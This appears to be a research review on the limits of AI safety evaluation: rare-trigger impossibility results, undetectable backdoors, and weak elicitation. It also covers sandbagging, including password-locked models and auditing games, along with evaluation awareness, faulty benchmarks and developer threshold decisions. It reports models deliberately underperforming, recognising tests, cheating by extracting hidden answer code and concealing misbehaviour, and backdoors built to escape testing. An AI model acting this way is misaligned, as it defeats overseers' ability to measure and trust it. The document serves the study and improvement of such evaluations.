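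If the environments overlap, one test can provide evidence about several of them. The evaluator draws inputs from a shared distribution $q$. To estimate the failure rate in environment $p_i$, the evaluator weights each result by $p_i(z)/q(z)$, which is how much more common the input $z$ is in that environment than in the tests. Large weights make the estimate unreliable, because a few results then dominate it. The chi-squared divergence measures this problem:

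$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if the environment often uses inputs that are rare in the tests. The chi-squared radius is the divergence for the worst-covered environment when the evaluator has chosen the best possible $q$:

$$V = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q).$$

Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests on the order of

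$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for all the environments together. For 100 environments with no inputs in common, $1+V$ is 100. If each environment instead draws evenly on half of a common question bank, $1+V$ is at most 2, and the evaluator needs about a fiftieth as many tests. The number of environments then matters only through its logarithm. The result even extends to infinitely many environments, provided that a finite set of them approximates all the others. For a broad group of natural protocols, Wu and colleagues also show that no cleverer analysis would remove the dependence on $V$.

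To choose $q$, the evaluator must know what the environments are. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, and a customer who drives only in a snowy region. If one test in 1,000 involves snow, the divergence for this customer is 999. An evaluator who thinks of snow can include it in half the tests and reduce the divergence to 1.

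These methods certify average failure rates to within $\varepsilon$. A model that fails on 1,000 inputs in a billion has an average failure rate of one in a million, which is too small to distinguish from zero at any practical tolerance.

### Rules that must hold everywhere

One exception is enough to disprove a claim such as "this model adds correctly" or "this program obeys its specification". Wu and colleagues study such claims using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The circuit takes a string of $n$ bits and outputs 1 on every input where the model fails. The evaluator tries to estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$.

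They prove that no evaluator who makes at most $T$ queries can do this for every small circuit with a success probability of two thirds if

$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{\,n-2}.$$

With 30 bits and a tolerance of 500 inputs, this rules out every evaluator who makes up to about 268,000 queries.

In the proof, a coin toss decides which of two models the evaluator tests. One model never fails, and the other fails on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs that starts at a random place. If the evaluator makes at most 268,000 queries, the chance that any of them falls inside the block is no more than one quarter. If none does, the evaluator sees the same outputs from either model. An estimate of 500 failures or fewer is then too low by more than 500 if the model is faulty, and a higher estimate is too high by more than 500 if the model is perfect. The evaluator is therefore wrong in at least half of those cases,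 or at least three eighths of the time overall, which is more than the permitted third.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because all the answers are the same until the first failure. The faulty model's simplicity does not help either. It only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, so an evaluator can make far more queries than the circuit has gates and still not find the block. Each query that finds no failure rules out at most 1,001 of the block's possible positions, out of about a billion. If each answer instead halved the number of possible positions, 30 answers would be enough to locate the block.

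Wu and colleagues prove this only for circuits, but they expect it to hold for neural networks too, including the transformers behind current language models. This is plausible because a small neural network can also compare numbers. However, the theorem shows only that some model in the class would defeat the evaluator, not how often training produces such a model.

### Always behaving and never being able

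The impossibility theorem applies directly to the claim that a model always behaves well, for instance that it refuses every harmful request. A single harmful request that the model complies with makes this claim false, even if nobody ever finds that request.

The other claim is that the model can never do a particular harmful thing. Taken literally, this is also a claim about every input, but a release decision rests on the narrower claim that no attacker could feasibly get the model to do it. An input that nobody can find doesn't contradict the narrower claim, so an input the evaluator missed matters mainly if attackers are more likely to find it than the evaluator was.

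Srivastava shows that a trigger can be rare in testing, however the evaluator searches, but common in use only if somebody has information that the evaluator lacks. If a trigger covers a small share of inputs and its location is random, the expected share of inputs that hit it after release is the same small number, whatever inputs people send.

Test inputs drawn from a fixed source can also differ from the inputs in actual use, as with the car and the snow, and this can make the results very misleading. Suppose the model causes harm only on trigger inputs, which make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and half of the inputs after release. By Srivastava's lower bound, every method of estimating the harm rate after release from 1,000 tests has an average error of at least 11 percentage points on some model.

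Attackers can also make more attempts than the evaluator. In the example with 1,000 triggers, one attacker who tries 100,000 random inputs has the same 9 percent chance of success as the evaluator. If 50 attackers do this separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 percent, and that person can tell the others. An attacker who has downloaded the model can also search its parameters.

The two claims also differ in how much a low success rate proves. A model that correctly adds only 1,000 of a billion pairs of numbers cannot add in any useful sense. An evaluator can show that it lacks this broad skill, at least when asked in the usual way, by testing it on random problems. If it gets all of 100 such problems wrong, its success rate is below about 3 percent. But 100 correct answers would fall far short of showing that the model *always* adds correctly. Finite testing is therefore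 better at ruling out a broad skill than at guaranteeing perfect conduct. This advantage disappears if a single success is enough to cause harm, as with a working design that people can copy, or if the model uses the skill only after a particular phrase.

### Failures that depend on few conditions

A finite test can support a universal claim if the evaluator knows something that connects the tested inputs to the untested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, 20 random queries will fail to detect that it is the wrong one about once in a million times.

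Software testers use the less demanding premise that each failure depends on only a few conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. These two conditions cause the failure whatever the other settings are. If no failure depends on more than $t$ conditions, the tester needs a covering array, which is a set of tests in which every combination of $t$ settings appears at least once.

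With four on-off conditions and $t=3$, eight of the 16 possible tests are enough, namely those with an even number of conditions on. For any settings of any three conditions, one setting of the fourth makes the number of on conditions even, so one of the eight tests contains that combination.

The standard example has ten on-off conditions. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, explains in a tutorial that this gives 1,024 possible tests and 120 ways to choose three conditions. Each group of three has eight possible settings, so there are 960 combinations to cover. A single test covers 120 of them, so at least eight tests are needed. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, prints an array that covers all 960 in 13 tests.

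The saving grows with the number of conditions. With 30 on-off conditions, as in the billion-input example, there are 32,480 combinations of three settings, and a random test has a one-in-eight chance of covering any given one. On average, 78 random tests leave fewer than one combination uncovered, so some set of 78 tests must cover them all. By the same argument, about 1,100 tests can cover every combination of six settings.

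The premise that a failure depends on at most six of the 30 on-off conditions reduces a billion tests to 1,100 because it excludes rare triggers. Any such failure occurs on at least one input in 64, or nearly 17 million inputs. A trigger that covers only about 1,000 inputs must fix about 20 conditions. A covering array for every combination of 20 conditions would need at least $2^{20}$ tests, or just over a million, so it would have little advantage over random search.

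Studies have counted how many conditions it takes to trigger real software failures. In a NASA database application, 67 percent of the failures each depended on a single value, and 98 percent on a combination of at most three. Across six studies of different kinds of software, NIST reports that the maximum ranged from four to six conditions, but it calls the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same upper limit of six for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

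Failure reports may underestimate the maximum number of conditions needed to trigger a fault, because a fault that needs 12 might never have caused a recorded failure. NIST's partial answer is that, in several studies, tests of all combinations of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But NIST also warns that the method cannot guarantee finding all defects.

This evidence comes from conventional software and does not establish a similar limit for language models. Prompts are longer than a short list of on-off settings, and each word has many more possible values. A covering array that tests every combination of $t$ conditions, each with $v$ possible values, needs at least $v^t$ tests. If a secret five-word phrase triggers a failure, and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, the failure depends on only five conditions, but covering every combination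 would take at least $10^{20}$ tests.

An evaluator could instead describe prompts by a few broad features, such as topic, language and tone, and test every combination of those. The guarantee would then hold only if the exact wording made no difference. That assumption is risky, because step-by-step prompting helped GPT-3 and a list of topics, languages and tones would not include such an instruction. Evaluators could look for a limit on how many elements a failure needs by taking prompts known to cause failures and removing one element at a time.

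### What the computability arguments prove

Some researchers argue that certification is impossible even for an evaluator who can read the whole model. They rely on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem about properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

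No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its output will be harmful. For any program $A$, we can write a second program that runs $A$ and then, if $A$ ever finishes, prints instructions for an attack. An algorithm that could tell whether any program is harmful could be applied to this second program to tell whether $A$ finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program.

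In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses Rice's theorem and results on the difficulty of checking neural networks to argue that no procedure can have three properties together: it never certifies an unsafe system, it certifies every safe one, and it always finishes in a reasonable time. Rice's theorem covers systems that can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models, with their limited context and numerical precision, are not such systems. For them the argument depends on a weaker result, that checking a neural network is NP-hard. No known method for solving NP-hard problems is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

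Agarwal's second argument assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them even though only one is safe. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. In Agarwal's main example, a system outputs 1 for every number $x$ above a threshold $\theta$, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that queries outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But one query at $x = 0.05$ does distinguish them. Because every system in the example follows a threshold rule, that query alone gives the right verdict for every threshold except exactly 0.05.

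Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units and tried to verify that its output stayed above a limit throughout a chosen region. The method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range guaranteed to contain the output. It certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region but was inconclusive for those covering 64 percent or more. This failure is a limitation of the method, because a network of this size divides its input space into at most 529 pieces and is linear on each, so a computer could check the whole region exactly in very little time.

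*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions on how the code changes, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search would settle the question for one fixed, finite system. Such a system could therefore be certified in principle, but the certificate would no longer be valid once the system changed.

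Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any method that inspects finitely many inputs and approves every system that passes on all of them will approve some unsafe system. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on exactly the inspected inputs and badly on all others. This requires knowing the inputs in advance, so an evaluator who chose new inputs at random after the system was finished would expose it almost immediately. A system that misbehaved on only a few inputs would be much harder to expose, but that difficulty comes from the rarity of the trigger and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

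Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not imply that there is a particular program nobody can check. Anyone who reads a program that only prints "hello" can see that it does nothing else. A regulator could also approve only systems whose safety the developer can prove. This policy would reject some safe systems, but Rice's theorem does not prevent it from rejecting every unsafe one.

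In practice, today's large language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess, with about $10^{44}$ positions, as an example of a finite search that no computer could complete.

### Backdoors designed to escape testing

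Hidden triggers can also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, so that anyone with the right key can change a few details of an application and get it approved.

Their first construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The bank would therefore learn nothing about the backdoor, however long it tested the model. This guarantee applies only to testers who can see the model's outputs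 but can't inspect the network.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the complete network and its training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same tampering, so they have not shown that large language models can contain this second kind of backdoor.

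Both constructions require a dishonest trainer. A developer testing a model it trained itself has less reason to fear this than a regulator or a company that downloaded someone else's model. If the trainer is dishonest, the reassurance from randomly placed triggers no longer holds, because the key holder can always activate a backdoor that a tester without the key will practically never find.

Some defences work without finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the trainer followed the procedure. It could also add random noise to each application, which can disrupt the altered details if the bank knows roughly how large the alterations are. Brief retraining is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

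Another defence checks each input as it arrives, so the evaluator does not have to certify all of them in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker must make the backdoor work on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, while changing the model's answers on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender can inspect the model and must decide whether a given input is the trigger.

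The defender can use the model's answers on other inputs to predict its answer on this one, repeat the prediction with new samples, and compare the majority prediction with the model's answer. With unlimited computing time, this works reliably if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of the given class can produce every possible pattern of answers. A more flexible class has a larger $d$, so changes must be smaller for the defender to catch them reliably.

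The result changes when the defender's computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues find a fast defence for decision trees of limited size when all inputs are equally likely. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works for the whole class of circuits. This proof does not settle whether a defender could detect a backdoor in a trained language model, because such a model is one particular circuit produced by a known kind of training.

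## Does failing a test show that the model lacks the ability?

Evaluators can misread results even on the inputs they did try, because a model may fail a task that it has the ability to do. More tests will not correct this if the same cause spoils all of them. Let $h$ be the probability that something about the setup, such as a missing tool or a broken grading program, hides the ability in every trial. If nothing hides it, a capable model succeeds at a rate of $p$ per trial. The chance that a capable model fails all $n$ trials is then

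$$h + (1-h)(1-p)^n.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. If $h$ is 0.2 and a model without the ability always fails, an evaluator who starts from even odds can never bring the probability that the model has the ability below about 17 percent, however many tests the model fails. To get any lower, the evaluator has to reduce $h$.

### Weak elicitation

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some tasks involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.05 out of 1 on these tasks. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

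Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, noticed that the test gave the model a whole source file and required an answer without any reasoning. They let the same model reason and gave it a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python. Its score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts explain little of the rise, since the model scored only 0.20 with twenty attempts on the original prompt.

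The gain varied widely between models. Given twenty attempts, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with the tools and 0.19 without them. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with the tools, but up to 0.72 when a sentence in the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability. An evaluator who tunes a setup on one model can therefore badly underestimate another model's ability.

Meta's practical conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers, because an isolated challenge always contains a bug and the solver knows where the input goes in. But an evaluator using a score threshold would have cleared GPT-4 Turbo at 5 percent, even though it could solve every task in the class.

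Newer models have the same problem in a different form. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 41 tasks that each require an exploit for a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns. Under the benchmark's original rules, more than 90% of runs ended early because the model stopped working on the task, sometimes after declaring that further progress was impossible.

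When the researchers prompted the models to continue, the average number of verified abilities per task, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo. They then focused on 21 tasks that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved completely. Over three runs per task, MiMo showed 32 percent of the abilities when it could stop at will and 53 percent when it had to continue. A better way of handling its notes on earlier work raised this to 67 percent.

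The models were unreliable when they labeled an ability impossible. In the cases the researchers could compare, DeepSeek later achieved 11 percent of the abilities it had labeled impossible, and MiMo achieved 14 percent. Success rates were about twice as high in runs without such a label, so the labels carried some information. Kang and colleagues caution that the difficulty of the tasks may explain both the labels and the failures, and that they studied only two models and one kind of target.

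A plateau in a model's results shows only that one method has stopped producing gains, so an evaluator cannot treat it as the limit of the model's ability. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 abilities between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, yet the new way of handling notes raised its final average on the 21 tasks from 5.95 to 6.65. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can do.

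### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real problems in open-source Python software, using hidden tests to check each fix. Results of this kind have informed judgements about danger, although the benchmark does not directly test for a dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), skill at such tasks was a key component of the "Medium" level in the company's risk category for model autonomy.

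To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138.

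In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. In one of these problems, the tests called a new function by a name that the description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every other problem and none of these would score 84 percent. Over the six months before the audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The 84 percent ceiling may therefore explain at least part of the apparent slowdown in the models' progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

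Faulty tasks account for a larger share of failures as models get better. Suppose 10 percent of the tasks in a battery are faulty and impossible to pass. A model that solves 20 percent of the sound tasks fails 82 percent of all tasks, and about one in eight of those failures is due to a faulty task. A model that solves 95 percent of the sound tasks fails 14.5 percent of all tasks, and more than two thirds of those failures are due to faulty tasks. Evaluators should therefore check the failures of their strongest models most carefully.

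OpenAI also found errors that could make scores too high. All the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem texts, presumably because these were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning recalled a detail from the software's release notes. For someone trying to rule out a danger, a score that is too high is safer than one that is too low. But the two errors can't be relied on to offset each other, because a leaked answer to one task doesn't show whether the model has an ability that a broken test has hidden in another.

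The first reviewers examined every problem and still let many faults through, so reading a task carefully is probably not enough. A stronger check is to have someone who has not seen the expected answer solve the task in the same environment and submit the result to the same grading program. A reference model known to have the ability can also do this.

### Models that hide an ability

A sound test with good tools can still miss an ability if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to sandbag. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues built "password-locked" models, which do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets the researchers confirm that the ability is still there. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that training on worked examples is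 known to bring out such a hidden ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute then tested whether evaluators could identify locked models without being told which they were. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests (the "sandbaggers"). A second team had 160 person-hours to identify them. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three other models. After 80 more person-hours, with permission to train the models, it found the missed sandbagger but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging all five.

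Training was much better at restoring the ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task returned both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. An evaluator certifying inability can accept this, because they need to know only how well the model performs after training, whatever held it back before. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

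Taylor and colleagues warn that a locked model's ability may be easier to bring out than that of a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. They made both sandbaggers from the same base model, and the ten models they used, including those in a trial round, were too few to estimate detection rates reliably. The exercise may also have been too hard in one respect, because a real sandbagger would probably have to reason about when to fail, and its overseers might be able to read that reasoning.

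Evaluators with full access can also intervene in a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such method was as effective as further training at recovering hidden ability on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models. Reading the internal activity for signs of deception has been less reliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the performance of such detectors varied from model to model and generalised poorly across types of deception.

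To sandbag only on tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for covert misconduct and recorded how often models showed awareness of being evaluated. That rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental OpenAI training run, which aimed at greater ability and included no safety training. When the researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness may confound the results.

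Those tests measured conduct, and a model that recognises a test of ability may still do its best. Much of the misconduct that evaluators have reported in 2026 raises scores. In July the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The experiments with locked models show that sandbagging is possible and hard to detect, but they do not measure how often ordinary training produces it.

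### When a model cheats

When a model cheats on a test, the evaluator may not know whether to record a success or a failure. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators fit a logistic curve to the model's results. If $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

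$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}.$$

The long tasks largely determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50 percent. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the horizon to over 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

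If the aim is to show that an ability is absent, marking a cheat as a failure is a poor default, because the evaluator would be assuming that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting the cheat as a success assumes that it could have, though finding a hole in a test environment does take some skill. Leaving out the attempt discards information about the longest tasks, and it gives too high an estimate if the model cheats mainly where it would otherwise fail.

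METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This argument assumes that abilities are correlated. It may well be correct, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. A more direct remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

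### Training the model on the task

The most direct way to address weak elicitation and sandbagging is to train the model on the task it failed. Experts write worked solutions, the developer fine-tunes the model on some of them, and the evaluator tests it on the rest. *Safety Cases* calls this the "gold standard" for inability arguments. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods in the examples.

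*Safety Cases* also names four ways such training could fail to bring out a real ability: the model might be able to do the task by some other method, the training process might not work properly, the examples might be too few or too similar, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, gives weaker evidence of inability because it can only strengthen what the model tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models trained to withhold an ability could resist reinforcement learning, but training on worked examples quickly recovered the ability.

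This reply works best for skills that experts already have and can write down, in tasks with a clear right answer. Many of the infrastructure challenges would qualify. The AI Security Institute doubts that such training is practical for messy, open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. It also notes that outside testers often cannot train the model. In the auditing game, training on a different set of tests did not help with models that sandbagged selectively, so the training examples should come from the same kind of task as the one being tested. For the most hazardous biology, writing those examples could itself be dangerous.

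This method needs training examples written by people, so it cannot reveal abilities beyond those of any expert. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of an AI system that discovers a new type of security vulnerability, for which nobody could have written training examples. The stronger a model is, the more of its possible abilities exceed those of any expert.

Heavy training can also make a test overstate what the model could already do, because the training may teach it something new. A model that succeeds after one example probably had most of the skill already, but if it needs 10,000, the skill may have come from the examples. Success after that much training still counts against the safety of an open-weight model, which outsiders can fine-tune, but it is weak evidence about a closed model that they can't.

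### The margin of safety

An evaluator who suspects that the tests underestimate a model can check whether the model falls short of the dangerous task by more than any plausible error. *Safety Cases* proposes testing the model on easier versions of the task, and on its component steps, to find the hardest test it can pass. The gap between that test and the dangerous task is the margin of safety. It has to be wide enough to allow for both the evaluator's mistakes and any gains from better software that users may later build around the model.

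Easier tasks also help to check the test itself. A capable model ought to pass the easy ones and fail more often as they get harder. If it fails tasks it can clearly do, the evaluator should suspect the tools or the grading. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 percent on a test that gave it no opportunity to work through the problems, so the low score was not evidence of a comfortable safety margin.

Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person a month, or 160 working hours. The table shows roughly how many times longer this is than METR's time horizon estimates for two OpenAI models. The earlier model is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR judged to be a low-risk incremental improvement with regard to automated AI research and rogue replication (a model surviving and copying itself outside human control).

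| Model and treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | Margin at the estimate | Margin at the upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 59 times | 27 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 14 times | 4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 2.3 times | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | none | none |

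The earlier model has a wide margin even on the cautious reading, but whether GPT-5.6 Sol has any margin depends on how cheating is scored. Relying on these figures also means assuming that an attacker needs the model to succeed half the time. Someone who can try repeatedly may accept one success in ten, and the model can succeed that often on longer tasks.

The V8 experiments by Kang and colleagues give some idea of how large a margin must be. The benchmark sorts its 16 abilities into five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Under the original rules, DeepSeek never got past the third tier on any of the 21 selected tasks, so it seemed to be two tiers short of a complete attack. That margin was not safe, because with longer runs and better notes, but no retraining, DeepSeek reached the top tier on two tasks and MiMo reached it on five.

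A margin gives no protection against deliberate underperformance, because a model that sandbags can fail the easy tasks too. The argument is therefore most convincing for weak models such as GPT-2, which lack both the dangerous skill and the awareness needed to hide it. *Safety Cases* rates the argument's maximum strength as high but expects it to fail for much more capable systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, leaving no margin to demonstrate.

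### Misuse and autonomous action

How much of a model's ability evaluators have to find depends on who would use the model. For misuse, *Safety Cases* asks only for a testing team that is "sufficiently competitive" with the misusers. Besides fine-tuning and versions without safety training, evaluators may have access to a model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the misusers would be amateurs on a monitored service, a thorough evaluation that finds no dangerous ability is fairly good evidence that they won't find one either.

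Testing has to be thorough, because making a model persist is cheap. In the V8 experiments, DeepSeek's most successful method cost an average of $2.82 per run, compared with $0.21 when the model could stop at will. An evaluator who stops the first time a model says a task is impossible has tried less hard than an amateur with a few dollars might.

The advantage largely disappears if attackers obtain the weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. They add that such attackers may not bother to steal a model that is no better than their own staff, but would have reason to invest heavily in stealing one that outperformed people or could automate attacks at scale. Attackers can also wait for other developers to catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed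 models released four to seven months earlier. Restricting a closed model may therefore keep a given level of skill from the public for only about half a year.

When the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, it may not be enough for evaluators to draw out every ability that a human misuser could. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misaligned system might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to draw out. Such a system may also have a reason to fail the test, which a model usually lacks when the concern is human misuse. Testing before release may also come too late, since the harm could begin during training or while the company uses the model internally.

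The moderately capable models in the V8 experiments gave up early when left alone and got further when somebody told them to continue. Evaluators who let such a model stop will underestimate what a persistent user could do with it, but may have a fair picture of what it would do unaided. This no longer holds once a model can build its own tools, manage its own notes and keep working without being told to.

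Sandbagging is harder to dismiss in the autonomous case, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the evidence can be ambiguous. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing a model before release cannot settle whether it has learned to do this, and that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

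## What do developers and regulators conclude from negative results today?

Developers still rely on the argument that their models lack the capabilities needed to cause the most serious dangers on their lists. For lesser dangers, test scores are now too high to support that argument. Since May 2025, companies have increasingly said only that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and have added safeguards.

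### From "too weak" to "cannot rule it out"

An early case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic had a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could substantially help people with a basic science background to obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company ran trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, had experts probe it, and set it virology tasks. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out help at the ASL-3 level, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. In a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the decision by saying that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's advice.

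Both approaches can use the same tests, but a developer who once let a model through on an unclear result now adds protections. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's reversed burden of proof has the same effect. Suppose that leaving out protections a model needs would be 20 times as harmful as adding protections it doesn't need. Protections are then worthwhile once the probability that the model has the dangerous capability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Few test batteries could push the probability that low for a strong model.

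Anthropic did not apply this reasoning to Claude Sonnet 4, which it released alongside Opus 4. It judged that Sonnet 4 remained below the thresholds of concern for bioweapons. The company repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model that is weaker than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous.

OpenAI moved in the same direction a little later. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one above it. When OpenAI released its o3 model in spring 2025, it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat the human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, but OpenAI placed the model below High and did not explain which results would have led it to decide otherwise. In July 2025, as a precaution,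 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software, as High for biology. In February 2026 it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with another model.

### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions.

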